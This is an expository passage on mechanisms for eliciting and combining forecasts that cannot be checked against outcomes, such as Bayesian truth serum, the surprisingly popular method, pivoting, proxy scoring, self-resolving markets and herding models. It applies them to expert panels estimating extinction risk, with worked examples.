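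Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) had a better benchmark in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, because honest reports of coin flips would be about 50% tails. They asked 3,854 workers on Mechanical Turk to flip a coin five times in private and paid them a cent for every head they reported. In the control group, 43% of the reported flips were tails. The share was 47% among people who were told that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top third of scorers would earn 50 cents. Telling people this removed more than half of the shortfall in tails.

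In a second experiment, about 3,000 workers rolled dice and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some of those who heard about the algorithm also saw the current score next to each possible answer. On a standard measure of how far the reports departed from those expected of fair dice, the control group scored 387, the group that only heard about the algorithm scored 148, and the group that also saw the scores scored 101. Most of the improvement came from announcing the algorithm, and the further difference between the groups with and without visible scores was not statistically significant.

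The theory gives no reason to expect the score itself to help here. The truth serum rewards honesty because a person can infer something about other people's opinions from her own, but she can't infer anything about their coin flips from hers. Frank and colleagues found that people who reported more heads also expected others to report more heads, and they take this as support for the method's main assumption. A simpler explanation is that people who cheat expect others to cheat too.

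Weaver and Prelec's last experiment supports the same conclusion. They asked 114 people to vote on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a federal agency that funds arts projects. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical. In a hypothetical vote with the truth serum, support was 47%, close to the result of the binding vote. The voters saw no scores and were told only that honesty would pay. When the researchers calculated the scores afterwards, votes in favour had earned +0.35 and votes against −0.10.

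For a survey of the public, it may not matter much why people become more honest. Weaver and Prelec even suggest that explaining the formula could confuse people or encourage them to game it. But experts on a small panel would probably ask how the scoring works, and many could follow the answer. On a panel of 12 like the one above, the organiser could not truthfully promise that honest answers would earn the highest expected score.

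### Sorting probabilities into bins

The truth serum needs a multiple-choice question, but a probability can be any number from 0% to 100%, so the usual solution is to sort the numbers into bins. In one of Prelec's examples, respondents choose their best estimate of the temperature change by 2100 from under 2°C, 2 to 5°C, 5 to 8°C and over 8°C. An extinction question would need bins that cover several orders of magnitude. Each expert would then have to predict the share of colleagues in every bin, which adds to the mental effort the method requires. *Eliciting health beliefs*, a recent paper on survey methods, lists that effort among the method's drawbacks.

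The more serious problem is at the edges. Suppose 20 experts answer as follows.

| Risk of extinction this century | Experts | Share | Geometric mean of predictions | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1% | 6 | 30% | 25% | +0.18 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 8 | 40% | 45% | −0.12 |
| 1% to 10% | 4 | 20% | 24% | −0.18 |
| 10% to 50% | 1 | 5% | 4% | +0.22 |
| Over 50% | 1 | 5% | 1% | +1.61 |

The expert who chose "over 50%" has by far the highest score. She may be sincere, but anyone else could have scored as high by choosing an empty bin. With 20 experts, one answer is 5% of the panel, so a bin that the group expects 1% of experts to choose becomes surprisingly common if one person picks it. Prelec's formula for finite groups doesn't prevent this. It leaves out each expert's own answer but adds one to the count, so an empty bin still comes out at 5%. An expert who believes the risk is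 0.5% and expects nobody to choose "over 50%" therefore has a strong incentive to choose it herself. In a panel of 1,000, one answer would be only 0.1%, and the incentive would disappear.

The organiser could merge the outer bins until he expects several experts in each. That would fix the incentive, but he could no longer tell an expert who thinks the risk is 0.05% from one who thinks it is one in a million. Choice matching avoids dividing by a tiny prediction, but if an expert is alone in her bin, there is nobody to match her with, and the organiser has to decide what to pay her.

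Predictions of zero make matters worse. If even one expert predicts that nobody will choose "over 50%", the geometric mean for that bin is zero. Anyone who then chooses it earns an infinite score, and the expert who predicted zero receives an infinite penalty. The organiser therefore has to replace zeros with some small number, and the choice of number greatly affects the scores. Suppose half the panel predicts 1% for the bin and the other half predicts zero. Replacing the zeros with 0.1% gives a lone expert in that bin a score of 2.8, while replacing them with one in a million gives her 6.2.

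## The surprisingly popular method: choosing an answer without knowing the truth

Bayesian truth serum uses the gap between actual and predicted answers to decide what to pay each person. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the same gap to decide which answer to accept from the group. They choose the answer that more people give than the group predicted. This method combines answers but does not by itself pay anyone, so respondents need some other reason to be honest.

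### Philadelphia and Columbia

The researchers asked 33 people at MIT whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and what percentage of the others would say that it is. According to Prelec's slides, 67% said yes, but the average prediction was 77%. "No" was therefore more popular than predicted, at 33% against 23%, so the rule selects it. The capital is Harrisburg, so the rule is right and a majority vote would be wrong. When the same group was asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, 64% said yes against a prediction of 59%. The rule and a majority vote both select "yes", which is correct.

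The rule can overturn a majority because people who know the truth often know that others get it wrong. Someone who thinks Philadelphia is the capital probably knows only that it is a large, historic city, and expects almost everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg can see why others would choose Philadelphia, and expect to be in the minority. Both groups predict many "yes" answers, so the actual share of "yes" is lower than predicted.

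Asking people how confident they were would not have helped, because the two sides were about equally confident. Prelec and his co-authors prove that no method can reliably find the right answer from votes and confidence alone. Their proof uses idealised versions of the two questions in which everyone reasons perfectly.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say "yes" | 67% | 67% |
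| Confidence of those who say "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say "no" | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction for "yes" | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical, so only the predictions can separate the two cases.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose 60% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know these two figures but not which case is true, so their predictions all fall between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual share is 60%, which is below the average prediction however people weigh the two possibilities.

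The general proof has two steps. First, people vote on evidence that bears on the truth, so an answer gets more votes in the world where it is correct than in the world where it is not. Second, each person's prediction is a weighted average of the answer's vote shares in the two worlds, so it cannot exceed the higher share. The average prediction for the correct answer is therefore below its actual vote share, unless everyone votes for it.

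The theorem covers questions with two possible answers and an unlimited number of respondents. Respondents must report honestly, share a prior, and know how common each opinion would be in each world. They may differ only in their private signals, which must be independent once the true world is fixed. The rule still works if people predict only the vote in the world they think more likely. If some cannot predict the vote and guess 50%, the result moves toward the majority's answer.

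With more than two answers, several can be more popular than predicted, so the rule needs an extra calculation. Let xₖ be the share who give answer k, and let P(i | k) be the share that people who answered k predict for answer i. The organiser chooses the answer with the highest value of

xₖ × Σᵢ P(i | k) / P(k | i).

These values are proportional to the probability that each group of respondents gives to the true answer. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, extend the idea to rankings, where predicting the votes for every possible order would take far too long. They found that even a little information about predictions helped the method outperform ordinary voting. An organiser could use a similar method to rank threats to humanity.

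### The example panel

In the high-risk world, half the experts say "above" and predict that 32% will do so, while the other half predict 15%. The average prediction is 24%, below the actual 50%, so the rule selects "above". In the low-risk world, only 10% say "above" and the average prediction is 17%, so the rule selects "below".

| World | Actual share for "above" | Average prediction | Selected answer |
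|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 50% | 24% | Above 1% |
| Low-risk | 10% | 17% | Below 1% |

With these predictions, the rule selects "above" whenever more than 18% of the panel gives that answer. This is the share every expert expected before forming her own judgment. The predictions let an organiser find this threshold without knowing the common prior, which he could otherwise have used to set it.

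If the rule selects "above", the panel's combined evidence fits the high-risk world better. This does not mean that extinction is likely. The rule gives no probability, so the risk might be 2% or 40%. The theorem identifies the best answer given the respondents' evidence, which may be incomplete or misleading. Prelec and his co-authors therefore recommend starting such questions with "Given current evidence".

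The rule's advantage over a majority vote also depends on the size of the panel. In the low-risk world, a panel of 20 will by chance include four or more "above" experts about 13% of the time, and the rule will then be wrong. A majority vote almost never makes that mistake, but it fails half the time in the high-risk world, counting ties as half a failure. Since the high-risk world has only a 20% chance, the two methods do about equally well overall, with the rule wrong 11% of the time and the majority vote 10%. With 100 experts, the rule would be wrong less than 1% of the time, and the majority vote would still be wrong about 10% of the time.

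A small minority could also manipulate the result. Suppose three experts on a panel of 20 answer "above". If everyone predicts honestly, the average prediction for the share answering "above" is 17.5%, so the actual share of 15% is too low for "above" to win. If all three instead predict 0%, the average drops to 12.6% and "above" wins. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the original rule assumes people do not act strategically. Prelec and his co-authors suggest discouraging such manipulation with truth serum payments, which penalise bad predictions.

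### The 2017 experiments

Prelec and his co-authors tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups totaling 116 people judged whether the largest city in each of the 50 US states was its capital. Another 39 people answered 80 general knowledge questions online, and 25 dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant. Art professionals and graduate students separately estimated the prices of 90 modern artworks. The researchers knew the right answers and did not use truth serum payments in any of the studies.

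Across all items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. Where the researchers measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than votes weighted by confidence. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge.

The questions gave the rule many mistakes to correct. Every question about a capital named the state's largest city, which is a tempting wrong answer in many states. The researchers also chose general knowledge questions so that the majority in a pilot had been wrong on about half of them. This was a reasonable way to test whether the rule can correct a majority, but we can't infer from the error reductions how much it would help on ordinary questions. Even on these questions, the gain on general knowledge was small, perhaps because people mostly predicted that others would split fairly evenly.

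The results for art may be the most relevant to extinction forecasts. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and so leaned toward a low price. That was sensible for one person, but a majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. The rule corrected for this by accepting the higher price when about 25% of the group chose it. Extinction experts may likewise all lean toward low estimates because they know that catastrophes are rare.

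### Football, elections and basketball

In the first test on future events, the rule did slightly worse than a majority vote. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, recruited 100 people online each week to predict the winners of all 256 games in an American football season. They focused on the people who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", about 18 a week. They first reported that the rule picked 174 winners, against 172.5 for a majority vote of the same people, with ties counting as half. Their *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* fixed a coding error and reduced the rule's total to 170. The rule did much worse when they included all 100 participants.

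The rule failed on a game between the Cleveland Browns and the Pittsburgh Steelers. Only 22% of the knowledgeable group expected the Browns to win, but the group had predicted that 20% would, so the rule selected the Browns, and the Steelers won. Each person in the group of 18 accounted for more than five percentage points, so the two-point gap could easily be noise.

*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three further tests. The researchers registered their plans in advance but departed from them in the basketball study. They also gave participants a quiz to avoid relying on self-reported expertise. The last column shows the accuracy of statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight.

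| Questions | Respondents | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| 216 football games | High scorers on the quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 US election races | All participants | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| 110 US election races | Self-rated experts | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| 110 US election races | High scorers on the quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
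| 465 basketball games | Mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

Among people with demonstrated knowledge, the rule beat the majority all three times, but the combined gain was only 12.5 correct predictions out of 791. Rutchick and his co-authors call their findings inconclusive. Among people who merely considered themselves experts, the rule did worse than a majority vote.

Nobody knew who would win these games, whereas some people did know the state capitals. Someone who picks an underdog may have noticed an injury that others missed or may simply like the team, and either way she knows that most people disagree with her. Lee and his co-authors say the key question is whether, and how often, a subgroup has real insight into a surprise result. The rule also needs people to predict others' answers well, and in their study the correlation between predicted and actual agreement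 was only about 0.3.

### Probabilities and quantities

The surprisingly popular rule picks an answer from a list, but the organiser of an extinction tournament usually wants a number. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) introduced a method called pivoting that produces one. Each person gives her own estimate and predicts the average of everyone else's. If the average estimate differs from the average prediction, the organiser moves the group's estimate further away from that prediction.

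The reasoning starts from the problem seen with the artworks. Suppose everyone knows the same shared information, which points to the value s, and each person also has private evidence that is right on average. The true value is θ. If people give the private evidence a weight of w, the average estimate in a large group is

f̄ = (1 − w)s + wθ.

It remains too close to s however many people take part. To predict the others' average, each person puts her own estimate in place of the unknown θ, so the average prediction is

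ḡ = (1 − w)s + wf̄.

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

θ = f̄ + (f̄ − ḡ)/w.

The organiser does not know w, but it cannot be more than 1, so the correction should be at least f̄ − ḡ, which is the amount minimal pivoting uses. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes doubling it. If w is 1, the doubled correction overshoots the truth by as much as the simple average falls short, and otherwise it does better than the average. Any larger multiple could do worse than the average.

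Two other methods use the same answers. Knowledge weighting weights each person so that the weighted group predicts the average estimate as accurately as possible. The surprising overshoot method finds the share of people who predict an average above the actual one, then selects the estimate with the same share of estimates above it.

Rilling compared these methods on data from 12 earlier experiments. The table gives the typical error for four of them, in the units of each task.

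| Task | Simple average | Minimal pivoting | Knowledge weighting | Surprising overshoot | Neutral pivoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 394 | 403 | 382 |
| General knowledge, first of five sets | 0.319 | 0.274 | 0.260 | 0.236 | 0.238 |
| Basketball, last 16 teams | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.424 | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| Basketball, last 64 teams | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.430 | 0.428 | 0.431 |

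Neutral pivoting beat the simple average in all 12 experiments and was the best method in eight. But like the surprisingly popular rule, it helped more when some people already knew the answer. It reduced the error by 25% on the general knowledge questions in the table, and by 3% or less on basketball games that nobody had yet seen.

### One adjustment, worked through

Five invented experts estimate the risk of extinction this century and predict the average of the others' estimates.

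| Expert | Her own estimate | Her prediction of the others' average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| B | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| C | 1% | 1.5% |
| D | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| E | 10% | 4.5% |
| Average | 3% | 2% |

Minimal pivoting gives 3% + (3% − 2%) = 4%, and neutral pivoting gives 5%. Only expert E predicts an average above 3%, so the surprising overshoot method selects 3.5%, the estimate with one in five estimates above it.

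The scale can change the direction of the adjustment. Because the estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, an organiser might prefer geometric means, which are 1.07% for the estimates and 1.56% for the predictions. Minimal pivoting on that scale gives

1.07% × (1.07 / 1.56) = 0.73%.

Strictly, the experts would then have to predict the geometric mean of the others' estimates, which might change their predictions. If their predictions stayed the same, the adjustment would lower the group's estimate instead of raising it. The theory favours ordinary averages because it models each person's private evidence as a sample of observed cases, but no such sample exists for human extinction.

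Pivoting can also produce impossible probabilities. If the average estimate is 2% and the average prediction is 4%, minimal pivoting gives zero and neutral pivoting gives −2%. The organiser can replace a negative result with zero, but zero isn't a useful estimate of the risk. In experiments with biased coins, Palley and Soll found that minimal pivoting helped less when the true probability was close to 0 or 1.

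### An informed minority or a self-aware one

The rule worked best on state capitals, where some respondents knew the answer. But nobody knows whether humanity will go extinct this century, and experts also disagree about how to weigh the evidence. The closest precedent for using the rule on such a question may be in Prelec's slides, which apply it to a survey of about 2,000 philosophers on 30 disputed questions. It favours rejecting physicalism, the view that the mind is entirely physical, by odds of 1.29 to 1, but there is no known answer to check this against.

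The theorem assumes that everyone starts with the same prior, so it treats every disagreement as a difference in private evidence. But philosophers who reject physicalism have mostly read the same arguments as those who accept it, and the same is probably true of experts who disagree about extinction. These experts may disagree because they started with different views about how often new technologies cause disasters, or about how far to trust an argument without precedents.

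Without that assumption, the selected answer can depend on how visible a minority is. Suppose 30% of a panel say the risk is above 1%, and correctly predict that 30% will say so. If the other 70% rarely meet these colleagues and predict only 10%, the average prediction is

0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16%,

so the rule selects "above". Now suppose that the minority gets a lot of press coverage, and the other 70% come to predict 40%. The average prediction rises to 37%, and the rule selects "below". Nobody has changed her mind about extinction or learned anything new about it.

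A minority answer can also be surprisingly popular and wrong. Suppose 10% of people believe the Moon landings were faked and expect 15% of others to agree, while everyone else expects only 5% to believe it. The average prediction is 6%, below the actual 10%, so the rule selects the answer that the landings were faked. The believers know that most people disagree with them and can probably explain why, just as the people who knew about Harrisburg could. Both minorities give the same kind of answers, so the organiser needs other evidence to tell them apart.

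A quiz like the one Rutchick and his co-authors used would screen out people who know little about the subject, but experts on both sides of the extinction question could probably pass it. A record of accurate forecasts on related short-run questions would be better evidence only if the skill carries over to forecasting extinction.

In an interview with MIT News for *Better wisdom from crowds*, Prelec roughly summarised the argument: "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". For forecasts of extinction, giving those people extra attention seems a better use of the method than letting it choose the answer. If more experts than predicted say the risk is high, an organiser has a good reason to ask them what evidence they think their colleagues have missed.

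## Scoring against an aggregate, a later forecaster or a later panel

The surprisingly popular method changes how an organiser combines answers. Other schemes keep an ordinary scoring rule but replace the missing outcome with an estimate, such as the crowd's average forecast, the last report in a sequence, or the judgement of a panel that meets years later.

### An estimate in place of the outcome

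Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, 2017) call such an estimate a proxy. Reciprocal scoring is similar and uses the other team's median as the proxy. Under the Brier score, a forecaster again does best by reporting the value she expects the proxy to have on average, so honesty is her best strategy only if that value equals her own belief. Witkowski and colleagues call such a proxy unbiased.

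An unbiased proxy can be very inaccurate. If the true probability is 3%, a proxy that is 0% half the time and 6% the other half is unbiased. The outcome itself, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, is also an unbiased proxy because it averages 3%. Ordinary scoring is therefore a special case of proxy scoring.

The proxy that Witkowski and colleagues tested shows what bias can do. They took the crowd's average forecast m and calculated

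m² / (m² + (1 − m)²),

which moves it away from 50%. An average of 70% becomes 84%. This makes sense when people hold different evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal chances, and two people each privately see one flip come up heads. Each should put the chance of heads on the next flip at 68%, but their combined evidence justifies 76%. If both saw the same flip, 68% would still be right.

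The same formula turns an average of 3% into 0.1%. A forecaster who believes the risk of extinction is 3%, and expects her colleagues to average 3%, would therefore do best by reporting 0.1%. Witkowski and colleagues think forecasters are unlikely to know how a proxy is biased, but here anyone who has read the formula can work out the bias. The organiser's choice between the plain average and the adjusted one changes her best report about thirtyfold, and he has no outcomes with which to check which average is closer to the truth.

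### Correcting for colleagues' mistakes

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018), by Liu, Wang and Chen, describes how to score forecasts against a proxy for the truth that is sometimes wrong, such as a colleague's yes-or-no answer. The organiser estimates how often such answers are yes when the truth is no, and no when the truth is yes. The rewards are then adjusted so that forecasters earn, on average, what they would have earned if the organiser had known the truth.

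Let S₁ be the reward her forecast would earn if the true answer were "yes", and S₀ the reward if it were "no". Let e₁ be the chance that a colleague wrongly says "no", and e₀ the chance that he wrongly says "yes". If the colleague says "yes", she receives

[(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁),

and if he says "no", she receives

[(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

On the example panel, an expert who judges "above" gives the high-risk world a probability of 56%. Under the Brier reward, that forecast would score 0.81 in the high-risk world and 0.69 in the low-risk one. Her colleagues wrongly say "below" half the time in the high-risk world and "above" a tenth of the time in the low-risk one. With these error rates, the formula gives her 0.96 if a colleague says "above" and 0.66 if he says "below". Her average score is then 0.81 in the high-risk world and 0.69 in the low-risk one, the same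 as if the organiser had scored her forecast knowing which world was real.

If the organiser has the right error rates, honesty is a forecaster's best strategy however her colleagues choose their answers, provided those answers carry some information. If they all say "below", their answers carry none, and the formula divides by zero because e₁ is 1 and e₀ is 0.

To learn the error rates, the organiser needs many questions. If half the panel says "above" on a single question, either "above" is right and half the panel missed it, or "below" is right and half the panel raised a false alarm. Patterns of agreement across many questions can separate these cases. With the panel's numbers, a given expert says "above" on 18% of questions, a given pair both say it on 5.8%, and a given three all say it on 2.6%. From these figures the organiser can calculate both error rates and the share of high-risk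 cases, as long as experts say "above" more often when it is true than when it is false. A set of ten questions would include only about two high-risk cases, far too few to measure how often experts miss them.

The calculation also assumes that experts make their mistakes independently and at the same rate on every question. If they have all accepted the same bad argument, they will agree on the wrong answer, and the organiser will conclude that they are accurate.

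### Finding good forecasters before the outcomes are known

An organiser can also use these scores to identify good forecasters without basing payment on them. Witkowski and colleagues tested this with data from the Good Judgment Project, which supplied forecasts of world events to US intelligence agencies. They tried to identify the better forecaster in each of 210 pairs who had at least 60 questions in common. They estimated that scores on 30 questions with known outcomes identified the better forecaster 82% of the time, compared with 73% for proxy scores on 30 questions. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better, probably because luck has a large effect on scores based on so few outcomes.

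In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023), Atanasov and Himmelstein compared proxy scores with other signs of skill, including tests and self-ratings, in 515 forecasters from the same project. They randomly split each person's questions in half and checked how well measures from one half predicted accuracy on the other. In the table, a higher correlation means that the measure predicted accuracy better.

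| Measure | Correlation with accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| Accuracy against outcomes | 0.74 |
| Proxy score, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| Proxy score, first forecast on each question | 0.52 |
| Making small changes when updating a forecast | 0.45 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge tests | 0.10 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

The proxy score was the best guide that did not require outcomes. It used a crowd average that the researchers had not tuned for the purpose, so a better average might make it a better guide.

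A smaller study had a cleaner design, because everyone forecast the same events at the same times. In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) analysed forecasts that 175 people made in five rounds about events such as the 2020 US presidential election. They gave each forecast the Brier score it would receive on average if the crowd's probabilities were correct. The correlation between this score and actual accuracy was 0.66. Atanasov and Himmelstein, describing the same data, report a correlation of 0.43 between scores on about half of the 11 events and accuracy on the others.

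The person with the best proxy score so far was roughly as accurate as the average of a much larger random group. The score mainly screened out people who made large errors. It was less good at separating strong forecasters from one another, and the people chosen by it were no more accurate than the full crowd. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (2023), Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho add that asking people to predict what others believe can also help identify talented forecasters.

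Atanasov and Himmelstein expect scores of this kind to be the most useful measure of skill in a public tournament on existential risk, where some questions run for a century. That is plausible if the aim is to remove careless forecasters. They also acknowledge that such scores may miss accurate forecasters with unusual views, which is a more serious problem when the crowd may be wrong. On the risk from AI, a proxy based on the 2022 superforecasters would favour much lower estimates than one based on the domain experts, so the organiser would have to decide which group to trust before using the scores to identify good forecasters.

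### A market that settles itself

The crowd average may contain less information than the best forecaster has. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) instead proposes scoring each person against someone who has seen her report and has further evidence. In this design, traders arrive one at a time. Each has some private evidence, sees all the earlier reports and gives a probability. After every report, the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.

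The last report, R, takes the place of the outcome. A trader who moves the market from q₀ to q earns

R × log(q / q₀) + (1 − R) × log((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)).

If a trader moves the forecast from 10% to 20% and the last trader reports 25%, she earns 0.085. If the last trader reports 5%, she loses 0.077. The organiser pays the last few traders a flat fee instead of scoring them. The organiser can also run the scheme as a market in contracts, where a "yes" contract pays 25 cents if the last report is 25%.

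This avoids the pull toward the common prior that ruined reciprocal scoring on the example panel. Suppose an "above" expert reports 55.6% for the high-risk world, and a second expert sees her report before giving his own. If he also judges "above", which she thinks has a 32.2% chance, he will report 86.2%. Otherwise he will report 41.0%. She therefore expects his report to be

0.322 × 86.2% + 0.678 × 41.0% = 55.6%,

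which is her own belief. If everyone is honest, a better-informed later trader is an unbiased proxy.

But a trader can influence the person she is scored against. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market starts at 50%, and the first trader's evidence can lead her to either 49% or 99%. The next trader knows almost nothing. If her evidence points to 49% and she reports it, he reports about the same and she scores −0.693. If she claims 99% instead, he believes her and she scores −0.055, because agreeing on a probability near 100% scores better than agreeing on one near 50%.

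The remedy is to put enough traders between her and the last one for their evidence to outweigh her lie. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if at least k more traders report after her, everyone reporting honestly, and believing that the others do, is an equilibrium in which any lie costs the liar money. This requires that

- all traders share a common prior, reason perfectly, care only about their average payment, and know this about one another;
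- different evidence always leads to different beliefs, so that later traders can work out what an earlier one saw;
- each trader's evidence is independent of the others' once the truth is fixed;
- nobody's evidence is arbitrarily weak or arbitrarily strong.

Theorists assume most of these conditions for ordinary prediction markets too, and only the last is new. With the example panel's numbers, the paper's formula gives k = 38, which is enough to guarantee honesty, though fewer traders might also work. If the organiser wants to score about 40 traders as well, he should end the market with a probability of 1 in 78 after each report. Each arriving trader would then have about a 39% chance of getting only the flat fee, which gives her no reason to work. The organiser would also need about 78 experts whose evidence does not overlap, and they would be hard to find for questions about extinction.

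The market still has uninformative equilibria, such as everyone repeating the same number. But then nobody improves on the previous report, so every forecaster the organiser scores earns zero, except possibly the first. This is an advantage over the original peer prediction scheme, in which giving a stock answer paid more than answering honestly.

### A stubborn last trader

The proof requires the last trader to learn from the earlier reports. Suppose that everyone knows he will say 1% whatever they report. The market stands at 10%, and a trader who arrives before him thinks that is right. She earns nothing by leaving it there, but if she moves it to 1%, she earns

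0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.10) + 0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.90) = 0.071.

That is about what the first expert on the example panel would earn on average for honestly reporting real evidence.

A suspicion about the last trader is enough to change her report. If she believes the risk is 10% but sees a 30% chance that the market will end with someone who always says 0.1%, her best report is 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 7%. Other traders who share her suspicion will lower their reports too, so even an open-minded last trader will see reports lower than the traders' real estimates. In an ordinary market, a trader who resists a mistaken consensus can still profit when the outcome is known, but here she loses money if the last trader shares the mistake.

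Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several late reports, which would reduce the influence of one stubborn trader, or placing trusted people at the end. Trusted people help only if they are open to persuasion.

The authors call for experiments, and there is little evidence so far. Lehmann describes a market on whether published research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. The repeat studies took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid traders according to the final prices, and the market turned out to be right about 75% of the time. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the studies' results, so we can't infer from this how they would trade if they knew they would be paid according to final prices. Lehmann compares an ordinary market settled at its own final price to a bubble, because nothing outside the market gives the contracts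 any value.

### Questions for a later judge

Some questions are hard to resolve because people disagree about a concept. An example is whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, will exist by a given date. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2026 the institute asked members of its expert panel whether most panellists would come to agree that AGI exists.

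Bostrom either affirms it or does not, so the organiser can use an ordinary proper scoring rule without assuming that any proxy is unbiased. The forecast is then about his statement, which is a slightly different matter from the technology. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 as she understands the term. She thinks Bostrom would affirm it 70% of the time if she was right, and 5% of the time if she was not. Her honest answer is

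0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 5% = 24.5%.

A panel's verdict depends less on one person's vocabulary, health and willingness to answer, but its membership may change before the question resolves.

This works for AGI because the judges will be able to examine the AI systems of their day and will only have to decide whether to call them AGI. A panel that meets in 2050 to judge the risk of extinction by 2100 will know more than we do, but it will still be forecasting, and it will exist only if humanity has survived until then.

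Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 10%, of which four percentage points fall before 2050. A panel can meet in 2050 only if humanity has survived until then, so she should expect even an unbiased panel to put the remaining risk at 6/96, or 6.25%. Her best report is therefore 6.25%, although she believes the risk is 10%. If the panel meets in 2030 and only half a point of the risk falls before then, her best report is about 9.5%. That is closer to her belief, but the panel will have had less time to learn anything new. The organiser could instead ask the survivors how high the risk had been at the start, counting the dangers that humanity escaped, but there would be no outcome to check their answer against either.

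## Whether the schemes resist herding and coordination

Scoring forecasters against one another leaves room for both herding and coordination, and a scheme that prevents one may not prevent the other. In herding, forecasters shift their reports toward what they expect others to say, so the organiser never learns some of what they know. Honest, hard-working people can do this without meaning to if they have all read the same famous estimate. In coordination, a group settles on an answer for a reason other than its truth, with or without an explicit agreement. They can do this without any evidence or work.

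### The beauty contest

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choices are closest to the average, so a reader who wants to win ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects others to pick, while the others do the same.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, turned this into a model in which people also care about the truth. Let θ be the true value. Everyone sees a published estimate y, and each forecaster also has private evidence that points to x. The published estimate has precision a and the private evidence has precision b, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. The forecaster puts a weight of r on agreeing with the others and 1 − r on being right. (In earlier formulas, r was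 a report.)

Her best estimate of the truth is

E(θ) = (ay + bx) / (a + b),

and her best report is

f = (1 − r) × E(θ) + r × (her expectation of the average report).

Suppose the others all give their private evidence a share k and the published estimate the rest. In a large group their private errors cancel, so she expects their average report to be k × E(θ) + (1 − k) × y. Putting this into her best report gives her own evidence x a share of

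(1 − r + rk) × b / (a + b).

In equilibrium she uses the same share as everyone else, so this must equal k. Solving for k gives

k = b(1 − r) / (a + b(1 − r)).

If r is zero, this is b / (a + b), the share an honest forecaster would use. Otherwise she treats her private evidence as if it had 1 − r times its real precision, and she counts the published estimate at its full precision. Morris and Shin prove that the model has no other equilibrium.

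In this example, the published extinction risk is 1%, a forecaster's private evidence points to 10%, and the two are equally precise. The values in the table were calculated in log-odds and converted back to probabilities, because the model requires an unbounded scale.

| Weight on agreement | Share given to private evidence | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2.2% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 1.2% |
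| 1 | 0% | 1% |

At a weight of 0.9, she would report 1.9% if she expected her colleagues to be honest. If she expected them to make the same adjustment, she would report 1.5%, and further rounds of this reasoning would bring her to 1.2%. People who stop after a round or two, as players in laboratory games often do, herd less than the formula predicts.

Adding forecasters does not help. If the truth is 10%, the average of a thousand such reports, taken in log-odds, is still about 1.2%. An organiser who knew k could in principle undo the distortion, but only if the reports were very precise. A forecaster whose evidence points to 3% reports 1.1%, and one whose evidence points to 10% reports 1.2%, so both report 1% if they round to the nearest whole number.

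A poor published estimate can be worse than none. If the estimate has only a tenth of the precision of each forecaster's own evidence, a forecaster who cares only about the truth can still use it to reduce her expected squared error by 9%. But if forecasters put a weight of 0.9 on agreeing with each other, each one's expected squared error is 2.75 times what it would be without the estimate.

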